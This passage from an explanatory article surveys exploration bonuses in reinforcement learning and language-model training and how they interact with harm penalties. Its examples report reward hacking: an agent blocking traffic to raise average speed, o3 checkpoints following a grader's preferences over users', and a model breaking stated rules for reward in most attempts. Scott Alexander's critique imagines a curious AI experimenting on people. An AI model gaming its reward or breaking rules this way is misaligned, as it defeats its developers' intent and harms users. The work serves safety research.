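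In one simulation of cars merging onto a motorway, the agent controlled some of the cars. The designers wanted short journeys, but the reward measured average speed. Larger networks learned to stop a car on the slip road so that the traffic behind it could not merge. This can raise the average speed even though a blocked driver never arrives. For example, if ten cars travel at 100 km/h and an eleventh stands still, the average is about 91 km/h. If letting the eleventh car merge slows every car to 80 km/h, the average is 80 km/h.

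In some of their environments, the true objective improved along with the flawed reward until the agents reached a certain level of capability, then fell sharply. Tests on weaker agents would not have revealed the problem. An agent whose exploration bonus outweighs its harm penalty might change just as suddenly, for example when it first learns to open a door. This is an extrapolation, since the agents tested had no exploration bonus.

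The 2022 experiments used small agents, each built for one task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, provides more recent evidence on language models. The researchers call a model reward-seeking if it acts on its beliefs about what the grader prefers. The grader is whatever scores the model's answers during training. Reward-seeking is hard to detect from behaviour alone because, as Apollo Research explains, a model that pursues the grader's approval and a model that pursues the intended goal act identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

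*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a video game agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, and nobody could tell that it wasn't looking for the coin until somebody moved the coin.

To separate the two explanations in language models, the researchers changed what the model believed. They trained two copies of the same model, each on its own set of invented documents. The sets matched except that they implied the grader had opposite preferences. If the copies then behave differently, their beliefs about the grader must have caused the difference. Because training has already instilled the belief, the test question need not mention a grader, which would reveal to the model that it is being tested.

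The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved partway through a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. These versions often followed the grader's preferences rather than those of users or developers.

Both lines of work make it more plausible that agents trained strongly for reward will find whatever behaviour the reward actually favours, including harmful behaviour whose novelty bonus exceeds its penalty. But neither measured this trade-off. In the motorway simulation the reward measured the wrong thing, whereas a bonus can outweigh a penalty even when both are computed exactly as intended. The work on o3 tested beliefs about graders, not responses to an exploration bonus, although some researchers now use novelty bonuses in language-model training. In the *SpecBench* tests of coding agents, stronger models exploited visible tests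 less, which is evidence that reward-seeking doesn't always increase with general ability.

### Why a perfect explorer is still at risk

Cohen and colleagues proved that asymptotically optimal agents eventually end up destroyed or incapacitated, so even learners this good never become able to explore without danger. The guarantee that these agents will come close to the best possible performance has to hold even in environments with changing rules or permanent traps, and they cannot restart. Much of reinforcement-learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that an agent can always get from any state to any other.

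The proof depends on a lemma that such an agent must keep trying everything. Suppose the agent pulls a dangerous lever three times and never touches it again. Its experience is equally consistent with the real environment and with one in which a fourth pull brings the maximum reward at every later step. The guarantee covers both environments, but in the second the agent would fall short of the best possible performance forever, which contradicts the guarantee. It must therefore pull the lever a fourth time, and the same argument applies after any finite number of pulls.

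If each pull has a chance of at least ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving k pulls is at most

(1 − ε)ᵏ

With ε = 0.01, this is below 1% after 500 pulls. The only alternative is incapacitation. Cohen and colleagues chose that word because an advanced agent in the real world that lost every means of destroying itself would lose much else as well. They give the example of mental hospitals, where staff know that a person can use even a pen for self-harm.

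The argument assumes that rewards do not stay near the maximum forever, since otherwise the agent might already be doing as well as any lever could make it do. The assumption seems mild, and Cohen and colleagues note that the existing agents with this guarantee try everything even without this assumption. Two of these agents explore when they expect to gain enough information. Since they have only a finite amount to learn, they explore less and less often but never stop permanently.

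A weaker form of the theorem covers agents whose shortfall disappears only on average over time. These agents either are destroyed or stop having regular opportunities to be destroyed, though rare opportunities may remain.

Cohen and colleagues worked with such general environments because they wanted to understand advanced agents in the real world. They conclude that progress in AI will not simply remove the problem, the way it might remove crashes by self-driving cars. The theorem supports this conclusion for agents with the guarantee, but it does not compare weaker agents with stronger ones, and "eventually" could mean after any length of time. An agent can also be very capable without having the guarantee.

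Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that weighs the likely benefit of each experiment. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent initially assigns a 50% chance that this step never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start has a value of about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, any later attempt has a value of at most about 0.46. This is below 0.5, so the agent stops exploring and may miss a real improvement.

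One of the three researchers faced this choice as a child, when he wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, but it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous. For an artificial agent in a dangerous environment, Cohen and colleagues propose leaving exploration to a trusted mentor. The more their agent, Mentee, expects to learn, the more often it asks the mentor to act. Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, a much weaker guarantee than approaching the best possible performance.

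### Would a maximally curious AI protect people?

Some people have hoped that curiosity would make a very capable AI safer. When Elon Musk launched xAI in July 2023, he argued that a maximally curious AI, one trying to understand the universe, would be on humanity's side because a universe with people is much more interesting than one without them. He said he likes Mars but finds it far less interesting than Earth.

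Musk proposes using the exploration bonus in place of a harm penalty. An AI that destroyed something interesting would lose all the bonuses it could still have earned from it. This can happen in simple cases such as *Breakout*, where curious agents learned to keep the ball in play because losing returned them to a familiar screen. People also keep producing new things, so the novelty they offer need not run out as it does in a video game.

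The writer Scott Alexander replied in *Contra the xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He liked the idea of valuing curiosity but thought it would not keep people safe. He argued that human civilisation would need to be more interesting than every other possible arrangement of the same matter, not just more interesting than an empty desert, because a very powerful AI could choose among all of them. It would be a remarkable coincidence, he thought, if today's civilisation were the most interesting.

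Alexander also doubted that an AI curious about people would want them to flourish. Scientists have built comfortable colonies for rats to see what would happen, but after finding out, they moved on to other experiments, some of them cruel. An AI might learn more from dissecting some people and simulating others than from leaving society alone. Even an AI that found human flourishing interesting at first would eventually learn most of what it could from it.

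This last objection is that the novelty bonus an AI gets from people would fade as they became familiar, leaving it less and less reason to preserve them. A bonus that does not fade can reward something of no value, as with the coin tosses in the alarm environment, where the best possible optimiser chose to watch random colours for as long as it ran. Curiosity would protect people only if they remained a better source of the bonus than anything the AI could replace them with, and a more capable AI has more alternatives.

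Alexander's other, practical objection was that developers do not know how to reliably give an AI a chosen goal, so a company that tried to build a maximally curious AI might get one that pursued a different goal. The coin-collecting agent is a small example. An exploration bonus determines what earns reward during training, but the trained agent may pursue something that merely coincided with that reward.

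## Novelty bonuses in language-model training

Exploration bonuses come from work on games and simulated robots, but since 2025 researchers have also used them to train language models. The bonus rewards a model for unfamiliar answers to problems whose solutions a program can check. A model can also earn it by writing nonsense, so each method needs a safeguard to keep the bonus from outweighing the reward for correct answers. Nobody appears to have measured whether these bonuses make language models more harmful.

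### Why models stop varying their answers

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and a program checks each one, for example by comparing the final number with the known solution. A common algorithm, GRPO, then computes each answer's advantage:

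advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, and one of eight answers is correct, the correct answer has an advantage of about 2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38.

This reward is the same for every correct solution. Training most often reinforces the working methods that the model already uses most, and rarer ones can disappear. Researchers track this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, while another always solves the first and never the second. Both score 50% with one attempt per problem, but with ten attempts the first model scores 99.9% and the second still scores 50%.

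Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Count Counts* that a maths model's outputs became less varied when they trained it for 260 steps instead of 120. Its average score on a single attempt rose from 40.5% to 41.0%, but its score with 8 to 256 attempts, depending on the benchmark, fell from 65.8% to 61.6%. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) cites several other studies that found a loss of variety. The size of the loss depends on the reward. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), models trained on instruction-following rewards kept 99% of their original variety on average, and those trained on code kept 88%.

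The simplest remedy is an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for staying uncertain about the next token. *Magistral* (2025) reports that this was unstable. With the same bonus weight, the model's entropy fell when it trained on maths alone and rose sharply when it trained on maths and code. Entropy also doesn't show whether an answer is new, which is what the classical bonuses try to measure.

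### Perplexity with a cap

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried counting. They converted each answer into a short code and counted how often each code came up, but most answers ended up with the same code or a neighbouring one. They then turned to perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model finds its own text. Their bonus is the logarithm of perplexity:

B = −(1/T)·Σ log π(token)

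T is the number of tokens in the answer, and π is the probability that the model gave each token. B is about 0.11 if every token had a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if every token had a probability of 0.01.

Zhang and colleagues point out that a language model solving a maths problem has a deterministic environment, since the next state is just the text so far plus the chosen token. The environment therefore has no equivalent of the noisy television. But the model can produce its own noise by writing improbable text, which a perplexity bonus would reward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, raises this objection.

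Dai and colleagues therefore capped the bonus at a fraction of the task reward:

total reward = r + ω·min(|r|/κ, α·B)

The task reward r is 1 or −1, ω is a bonus weight that falls during training, and the researchers set κ = 3 and α = 1. With ω = 1, the bonus can never exceed a third. The table compares a confident correct answer with wrong gibberish:

| Answer | Task reward | Total without cap | Total with cap |
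|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, token probability 0.9 | 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Wrong, token probability 0.01 | −1 | 3.61 | −0.67 |

Without the cap, the gibberish wins easily. With it, every correct answer scores at least 1 and every wrong one at most −0.67.

On four maths benchmarks, the capped bonus raised the average score of a model with 4 billion parameters from 48.2% to 50.6%. When Dai and colleagues kept ω constant throughout training, the gain disappeared. The bonus also kept the model more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, because confident mistakes earned the smallest bonus and training discouraged them most. In ordinary training, the model gradually became equally confident in both. A second version, which rewards disagreement among several estimates of the expected reward, behaved more like a count-based bonus and shrank as training went on.

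But on problems that the model cannot yet solve, the bonus alone determines which answers training reinforces, however low the cap. This follows from the formula for the advantage, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards and so magnifies small differences. Suppose all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong. Seven earn a bonus of 0.1, and the eighth, which is gibberish, earns the maximum of a third. The gibberish then gets an advantage of about 2.65, the same as a lone correct answer would get.

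### Pseudo-counts on a budget

Zhang and colleagues found a way to count without density models or codes. Each time a piece of text comes up, their method draws 20 random coin flips, each 1 or −1, and trains a second network to predict them. Since the flips are random, the best prediction for each one is its average over all visits to that text so far. After N visits, the expected square of that average is 1/N. The square of the network's output therefore estimates 1/N, and its square root gives the classical bonus of 1/√N. Because the network can generalise to similar text, the count does not depend on exact repetition.

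The method then limits where the model can earn the bonus. In the maths experiments, it keeps only the 30% of tokens with the highest bonus in each answer. It drops isolated tokens from this set and keeps runs of neighbouring ones. A final filter excludes text that would earn the bonus without helping to solve the problem, such as meaningless repetition, needless code or rare characters.

Zhang and colleagues also cap the effect of what remains. If A is the advantage from the task reward alone, the new advantage can be at most

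1.5·A if A is positive, and 0.5·A if A is negative

The bonus can raise a wrong answer's advantage from −0.38 to −0.19 but never above zero, so training always discourages that answer. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and so is the cap, which closes the gap in CDE. However, the bonus then gives no guidance on problems that the model has never solved, which bonuses in games such as *Montezuma's Revenge* were meant to provide.

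With all these safeguards, the bonus raised the average single-attempt score on six maths benchmarks from 40.5% to 42.2%, and the score with many attempts from 65.8% to 67.4%. Without the filter for irrelevant content, the scores were 38.9% and 63.8%, lower than with no bonus, even though the other filters and the cap were still in place. Someone had to recognise the irrelevant content and write a rule against it, much as someone has to list the harms in a cost function.

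Another possible safeguard is to multiply the novelty bonus by the quality reward instead of adding them. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) uses a trained classifier to detect whether answers differ in meaning, then multiplies this measure of variety by the answer's quality, so an answer with zero quality gets no reward for variety.

### A separate explorer

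Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, pay the bonus only for correct answers. In the notation used so far, their reward is

r_correct + β·r_novelty·[1 if correct, otherwise 0] + r_length

where r_correct is 1 or −1 and r_length, between −1 and 0, penalises answers that run close to the length limit. A correct answer scores at least 0 and a wrong one at most −1, so no value of β can make a wrong answer win. The rule resembles lexical priority, in which a lower objective counts only among options that are equally good on the higher one. Punjwani and Goldblum adopted it because training became unstable when every answer could earn the bonus. The model could then increase its reward by producing what they call "novel garbage".

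The r_novelty term uses random network distillation on the language model's internal activations rather than on the text. These activations come from layers a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model, and are averaged over the tokens of the answer.

Even with the correct-answers-only rule, the bonus hurt performance when the researchers applied it directly to the model they wanted to improve. They trained three small models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for 300 steps, with four problems per step and 16 answers per problem (19,200 answers in all). With a bonus weight of β = 0.5, the models scored slightly lower on maths than models trained without it. They also fell below their own starting scores on tests of general knowledge, logic and instruction following.

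Punjwani and Goldblum attribute this loss to how little the reward covers. A model could forget most of Wikipedia and still solve maths problems, so the reward would not reflect the damage or lead training to repair it. They describe the drops as modest and suspect that longer training would cause larger ones, but they have not tested this.

Their solution, Exploration-Distillation or ExpDis, trains two copies of the model:

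1. The explorer trains with the bonus for 200 steps.
2. A filter keeps the explorer's correct answers, provided that they finish within the token limit and contain no repetition loops. It then picks the shortest one for each problem, up to 500 in total.
3. The student, a fresh copy of the original model, learns to imitate these answers.
4. The student trains for another 100 steps with no bonus.

The student receives text from the explorer but not its parameters. If the explorer has forgotten some chemistry, its correct maths solutions may not reflect this, and the student keeps the chemistry it started with. In the full version, several explorers train in parallel and the cycle repeats, with β falling from 0.75 to 0.25 over four rounds. The total number of training steps stays at 300. A few months earlier, the survey by Yang and colleagues had suggested using separate policies for exploration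 because they make training more stable in classical reinforcement learning.

Punjwani and Goldblum tested the models on seven maths benchmarks and averaged five of them, because the models already scored close to the maximum on the other two. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt, followed by the percentage solved within 64:

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Ministral-3-3B |
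|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 / 73.8 | 61.1 / 79.9 | 28.0 / 56.5 |
| DAPO | 45.6 / 74.6 | 62.6 / 81.1 | 29.6 / 60.1 |
| DAPO with bonus | 45.1 / 74.4 | 62.2 / 80.8 | 29.2 / 59.2 |
| DAPO, 1,200 steps | 47.3 / 76.2 | 63.6 / 82.8 | 30.9 / 62.4 |
| ExpDis, one round | 48.9 / 77.8 | 64.7 / 84.5 | 32.2 / 64.6 |
| ExpDis, full version | 51.8 / 83.0 | 66.5 / 87.6 | 34.8 / 72.6 |

A single round of ExpDis beat ordinary training that ran four times as long, and the student did not lose general ability. The bonus did damage when applied directly but was useful when only the filtered answers reached the final model.

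The explorers could behave very badly. With β = 2, the explorer based on the smallest model gave an average of 23.6 different final answers to each problem from a 2024 mathematics contest, compared with 8.9 for the original model. Each problem has one right answer, so nearly all of the explorer's different answers were wrong, even though wrong answers earned no bonus. The student still outscored the original model, but the very large bonus made the student's wording less varied than the original model's.

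Both the filter and the final training stage mattered. On the same contest, ordinary DAPO scored 50.1% and a single round of ExpDis scored 52.8%. Imitating unfiltered explorer answers before the final stage gave 49.8%, and so did imitating filtered answers without the final stage.

The filter checks the final answer, not the reasoning behind it. Punjwani and Goldblum found that the bonus usually made the explorer's reasoning support its answers less well, although the effect was mild by the last round. An undesirable habit could also pass the filter if it appears in short, correct solutions.

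### What the safeguards would do for a harm penalty

All three safeguards protect correctness, and none of the three studies included a harm penalty. Suppose a designer subtracts 0.2 from the reward when a correct answer is harmful, then applies CDE's cap with κ = 3 and ω = 1. A harmful correct answer scores between 0.8 and 1.07, depending on its novelty, and a harmless one between 1 and 1.33. An unfamiliar harmful answer can therefore score higher than a familiar harmless one. The penalty must be at least 0.25 to prevent this.

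ExpDis's rule would give less protection, because it sets no upper limit on the bonus for correct answers. With a large enough β, a novel solution that deletes a user's files while reaching the right result would earn more reward than an ordinary one. A designer could give the bonus only to answers that are both correct and harmless, but this covers only the harms that the checking program can detect.

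The difference hardly matters in maths problems, since a written solution rarely hurts anyone, but it matters more for agents that use tools. For that reason, *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026), which proposes rewarding agents for varied behaviour, advises developers to combine this reward with safety constraints.

### The missing measurements of harm

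The loss of general ability in ExpDis suggests that training with a bonus can erode behaviour that the reward does not cover, which includes refusing dangerous requests when the reward covers only maths. But a lower score on a knowledge test does not measure harm, and a model that has forgotten some chemistry may even be less useful to somebody planning an attack. No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured refusals or harmful outputs before and after training with a novelty bonus. The studies of CDE, pseudo-counts and ExpDis tested problem-solving, and the ExpDis study also tested general ability.

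The closest evidence comes from the same kind of training without a novelty bonus. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) gave models about 1,400 harmful prompts before and after training them on maths or code. On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after this training, but it rose by 24.8 points in models trained to imitate worked solutions instead.

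Some of the averaged results differ greatly. On the largest set of prompts, the share of harmful answers from a maths model fell from 62.6% to 38% in one training run. For a 32-billion-parameter model that had already learned to follow instructions and usually gave safe answers, the share rose from 9.9% to 15.7%. Training on checked answers can therefore weaken existing safety behaviour even without a bonus, although the larger model's share did not rise consistently on the four smaller sets.

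Cho and colleagues also offer a theory of when safety should survive. Their training objective includes a penalty, with weight k, for drifting away from the original model. The best policy then changes the probability of each way of answering according to

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(success rate / k)

If harmful ways of answering are no more successful than safe ones, the share of harmful answers stays the same. A novelty bonus would add another term to the exponent, so harm could increase if harmful answers were more novel than safe ones. This is plausible for a model that has learned to refuse, because its refusals are familiar and a perplexity bonus would give an unusual harmful reply a larger reward. Training on maths problems alone would not reward such replies directly, because the problems contain no harmful requests. The theory also depends on the penalty for drifting,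 which neither CDE nor ExpDis used.

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, measured unwanted behaviour directly, again without a novelty bonus. A model with 4 billion parameters carried out simulated office and computing tasks in which breaking a stated rule could earn more reward. For example, it could complete more jobs by making more requests to an outside service than it was allowed. When a quarter of the training tasks contained such a conflict between rule and reward, the model gained extra reward by breaking the rule in 97.9% of attempts at one type of task after 128 training updates.

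A penalty of 1 for any violation reduced the problem. On 32 new tasks with changing rules, the model trained with the penalty finished the work without a violation 89.1% of the time, compared with 53.1% for the model trained on the task reward alone. Shen shows that, in theory, obedience becomes the best policy once the penalty exceeds the most extra reward a violation could earn. A novelty bonus would raise this threshold by the extra bonus a violation could earn compared with obedience.

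Rewarding exploration does not always make a model less safe. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes a model that earns one reward for considering harmful lines of reasoning and a separate one for ending with a safe answer. The model refused fewer harmless requests without becoming less safe. However, the first reward was specifically for harmful reasoning, not for novelty.

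The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run because Punjwani and Goldblum have released their code and trained models. Other researchers could test the original model, the model trained without a bonus, the model trained with one, the explorer and the student on the harmful prompts used by Cho and colleagues. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) already measures both variety and the share of malicious requests that a model fails to refuse, though for models that learn by imitation. If the bonus weakens refusals, the explorer should answer more harmful prompts than a model trained equally long without a bonus. Testing the student would then show whether the filter prevents this damage as well as the loss of general knowledge.

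## Reducing or correcting the bonus

The caps on novelty bonuses for language models rely on a program that checks whether answers are correct. Without one, designers can shrink the bonus weight β, let an algorithm adjust it during training, or rewrite the bonus so that later deductions cancel it. These methods can keep the bonus from distorting the final policy, but they do much less to reduce harm that the agent causes while it learns.

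### Why no single weight works everywhere

The best β for one task can be useless for another that looks almost the same. In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) tuned β by hand for three bonuses on small grid maps. For Pathak and colleagues' curiosity bonus, they settled on 0.1 for an 8 × 8 map with a locked door and 0.000001 for a map of the same size with two coloured doors. A harm penalty that easily outweighs the bonus at the lower β may be far too small to do so at the higher one.

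Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, had the same trouble with Atari games. They tried several weights for random network distillation on a selection of games, and none gave a consistent improvement. The right weight was also hard to guess. Agents did better with a large bonus than a small one on *James Bond*, even though researchers regard it as easy to explore.

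Normalisation is a partial remedy. Random network distillation already divides the bonus by a running estimate of how much it varies. Chen and colleagues found that also normalising the task reward slightly improved agents' performance.

But normalising the task reward can weaken a harm penalty that is part of it. Suppose the penalty is 1 and the divisor rises from 1 to 10 when the agent discovers some large rewards. The penalty falls to 0.1, while the bonus stays the same. With β = 1, the one-step agent from earlier would enter a harmful state about once under the original penalty and about 100 times under the reduced one.

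### Letting the bonus decay

Designers often start with a large β and reduce it, since exploration matters most early on. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* tests the schedule

β(t) = 1/(1 + c·t)

where c sets the speed of the decay. With c = 0.1, the weight falls to a half at t = 10 and to a tenth at t = 90. In two small grid tasks, a very fast decay (c = 100,000) soon brought agents close to the maximum return. With c = 0.1 they earned less at first but later found better policies.

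A decaying β also reduces how many harmful entries the agent makes before the penalty outweighs the bonus. In the one-step example, halving β cuts that number from 100 to 25. If the agent has already made 60 harmful entries when β is halved, it stops at once, but the change doesn't undo those entries.

If β decays before the agent understands the hazards, the agent can settle on a dangerous habit. For example, a shortcut might save 0.05 per trip but bring a penalty of 5 on one trip in 50, or 0.1 per trip on average. After 20 trips, the agent has about a two in three chance of never having met the penalty. If it hasn't and stops exploring then, it will keep using the shortcut and learn about the hazard by causing harm in ordinary use. It may also never find a safer route that a few more detours would have revealed. Conversely, an agent that meets a penalty on its first trip along a fairly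 safe route may avoid that route for good.

Reducing the bonus too early can also ruin performance. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, reduced the bonus's weight steadily to zero over the first half of training on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agents did well at first, but their scores dropped rapidly as the weight approached zero and never recovered. Designers therefore have a reason to keep the bonus for longer than would be best for avoiding harm.

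### Separate estimates for the task and the bonus

Reducing β has a delayed effect because an agent's value estimates still contain bonuses from the past. Morere and Ramos avoid this by learning two estimates for each action: Q, the task reward that the agent expects from then on, and U, the bonus that it expects. The agent picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + β·U(s, a)

Suppose a safe action has Q = 1 and U = 0, and a risky one has Q = 0.8 and U = 3. With β = 0.1, the totals Q + βU are 1 and 1.1, so the agent takes the risky action. If the agent stores Q and U separately, it switches to the safe action as soon as the designer sets β to zero. An agent that stores only the totals has to relearn them before it switches.

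One experiment compared an agent that used separate estimates with one that used a combined estimate in Cliff Walking, a grid task in which the agent gets 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for falling off a cliff. After 30 episodes, the bonus was switched off and all learning was stopped. The agent with separate estimates kept performing well, while the returns of the agent with a combined estimate collapsed. Stopping learning put the combined estimate at a disadvantage, since that agent might have recovered with further learning.

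In a second task, a taxi had to deliver a passenger and lost 0.1 for each pick-up or drop-off in the wrong place. Exploration stopped once the agent passed a test of its performance. Agents with separate estimates passed after 111 episodes on average and then scored 0.08 per episode. Those with combined estimates needed 242 episodes and then scored −33.26 per episode, a score that would take more than 300 wrong pick-ups and drop-offs.

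These are among the few experiments that test an exploration bonus against a penalty for mistakes, and they suggest that separate estimates make it much safer to turn the bonus off. The agent in the example still takes the risky action as long as β is 0.1, so separate estimates do not make exploration itself safer.

### Adjusting the weight automatically

Chen and colleagues wanted an algorithm to choose the weight. Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), maximises the sum of task reward and bonus subject to a constraint:

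task reward of the mixed policy = task reward of the best task-only policy

The mixed policy trains on both rewards, and the task-only policy ignores the bonus. Nobody knows in advance how well the best task-only policy would do, so EIPO trains one alongside the mixed policy as a stand-in. The mixed policy's reward at each step is

(1 + α)·r_task + r_bonus

where α is a Lagrange multiplier and r_bonus already includes its starting weight. Training alternates between two stages:

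1. The mixed policy plays, and the algorithm uses its experience to improve the task-only policy. This works only if the two policies behave similarly, so the algorithm limits how far they can drift apart in one update.
2. The task-only policy plays, and the algorithm uses its experience to improve the mixed policy.

Each stage lasts until it stops making progress. At the end of the second, the algorithm estimates how much task reward each policy earns and updates α:

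α ← α − step size × (mixed policy's task reward − task-only policy's task reward)

If α is 1, the step size is 0.1, and the mixed policy earns 6 while the other policy earns 10, α rises to 1.4 and the bonus counts for less. If the mixed policy earns more, α falls and the bonus counts for more.

In a small test, the agent received a reward of 1 for every step it spent at a goal at the top of a map. Dots in a corridor at the bottom changed position each episode and so kept producing a novelty bonus. The dots distracted an agent with a fixed weight. With EIPO, α fell for the first half-million steps, levelled off when the agent found the goal, and then rose as the agent concentrated on it.

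Chen and colleagues then ran EIPO on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game. They measured the probability that a run with one method beats a run with another, averaged over the games. Random network distillation with a fixed weight beat training without a bonus 49% of the time, no better than chance. EIPO with the same bonus beat training without a bonus 65% of the time, and it beat a steadily decaying weight 59% of the time. In some games α fell late in training, which no fixed decay schedule would have allowed. EIPO's gains were less consistent with the curiosity bonus of Pathak and colleagues than with random network distillation.

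### EIPO and harm

EIPO's constraint applies only to task reward. Suppose the task-only policy earns a task reward of 10 without harming anything, and the mixed policy earns the same reward but breaks five vases in search of novelty. The constraint still holds, so α does not change.

Adding a separate harm penalty to the mixed policy's reward would not be enough:

(1 + α)·r_task + r_bonus − λ·c

When α rises from 0 to 1, task reward counts double and the penalty stays the same, so harm becomes cheaper relative to the task. The designer has to count harm as part of the task reward:

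(1 + α)·(r_task − λ·c) + r_bonus

Breaking five vases now makes the mixed policy score lower, and α rises until the bonus no longer outweighs the penalty for breaking them. With α = 1, the one-step agent's harmful entries fall from 100 to 25. But task reward can still offset the harm penalty. With λ = 1, a policy that earns 15 from the task and breaks five vases scores the same as one that earns 10 and breaks none. Preventing this requires a higher λ or a limit on the harm itself.

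The constraint also gives little protection early in training. The task-only policy is still poor at that stage, so the mixed policy easily matches it, and α can fall when the agent knows least about the hazards. This is an inference from how α works, since none of the experiments measured harm.

### Bonuses that cancel out

Potential-based shaping lets designers guide an agent without having to find the right β. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced it in 1999. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent for each move from s to s′:

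γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains reward by moving to a state with a higher potential and loses it by moving back. This keeps the agent from collecting extra reward at the expense of its task, a failure that *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) tries to prevent for exploration bonuses. In a well-known case from 1998, a simulated cyclist was rewarded for moving towards its goal but not penalised for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. With a potential, it would have lost as much reward riding away from the goal as it gained riding towards it.

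The cancellation works for any path. Over T steps, the discounted payments are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so do all the later ones except the last. What remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the task never ends, the first term shrinks to zero, as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the task has an end, the designer sets the potential there to zero. Either way, every policy receives the same total, −Φ(s₀), from a given starting state, so adding it cannot change which policy is best.

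Under the theorem, adding a potential-based bonus does not change which policies are optimal for the designer's original reward. If that reward is r_task − λ·c, no potential, however large, can make a harmful policy optimal if it was not optimal before. But if λ is so low that a harmful policy is already optimal, that policy remains optimal after the bonus is added.

Ordinary exploration bonuses do not have this form. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) notes that two recent bonuses, E3B and NovelD, may therefore change the best policy. Designers can instead build a bonus as a potential from the start, as *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) does. The potential can depend on everything the agent has experienced. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) give the example of a potential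 equal to the number of different states visited so far. Once that number stops rising, the agent receives the same small penalty at every step, whatever it does, so the bonus no longer affects its choices. They prove that bounded potentials that never decrease leave the best final policy unchanged. They recommend such guarantees because more powerful algorithms may get better at exploiting flawed rewards.

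### Paying the bonus back

Forbes and colleagues found a way to convert most existing bonuses without designing a potential. Their method, Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM), pays the bonus as usual and takes all of it back at the last step of the episode. Because of discounting, a bonus of 1 that the agent received k steps before the end requires a repayment of

1/γᵏ

The bonuses still guide the agent's exploration, and because they are not taken back until the last step, the agent is slow to learn that they have no net value. A second version first subtracts the average bonus, so that the last step does not always bring a large penalty.

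One test of PBIM used a grid where the agent had to fetch a key and open a door. When the bonus was large enough to often change the best policy, the agent with the uncorrected bonus needed 6.07 million steps to learn the task and then took 62 steps per episode. With the second version of PBIM, the agent needed 1.26 million steps and then took 51 per episode. When the bonus was smaller, the agent learned slightly faster without the correction. In Cliff Walking, random network distillation distracted the agent so much that it never reached the goal, while the agent with the second version of PBIM did as well as one with no bonus.

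*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) generalised the idea to any schedule that subtracts each bonus exactly once, a method called Generalized Reward Matching (GRM). The guarantee holds only if a bonus does not depend on what the agent does later. This excludes most empowerment bonuses, the kind that can compete with a harm penalty indefinitely.

Long episodes cause another problem, because the amount needed to cancel a bonus grows with the delay. With γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 requires subtracting about 2.7 after 100 steps and about 23,000 after 1,000. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents with PBIM never scored a point, though each version was run only once. GRM worked best when it cancelled each bonus after one step, but it still did worse than uncorrected random network distillation.

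The 2025 successor, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), changes the bonus only where the bonus would alter which action the agent prefers. If one action is worth 10 for the task and another 8, and the bonus adds 3 to the second, ADOPS reduces the bonus until the second action is slightly less attractive than the first. It does not need the assumption that rules out empowerment. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a variant that phases in the correction during training scored significantly higher than random network distillation, with 20 runs of each. The optimality proof applies once training has converged and requires accurate value estimates.

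### How far correction changes behaviour

Most of these studies compare scores, which can hide a change in what the agent actually does. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues also recorded where trained agents spent their time. They used a count-based bonus, a curiosity bonus and an entropy bonus, each with and without GRM. The table compares each agent with one trained without a bonus. A value of 0 means that the two spent their time on the same squares, and 2 means that they had no squares in common. Each cell gives the value without GRM, then with it:

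| Bonus | Locked door | Empty room | Four rooms | Two doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
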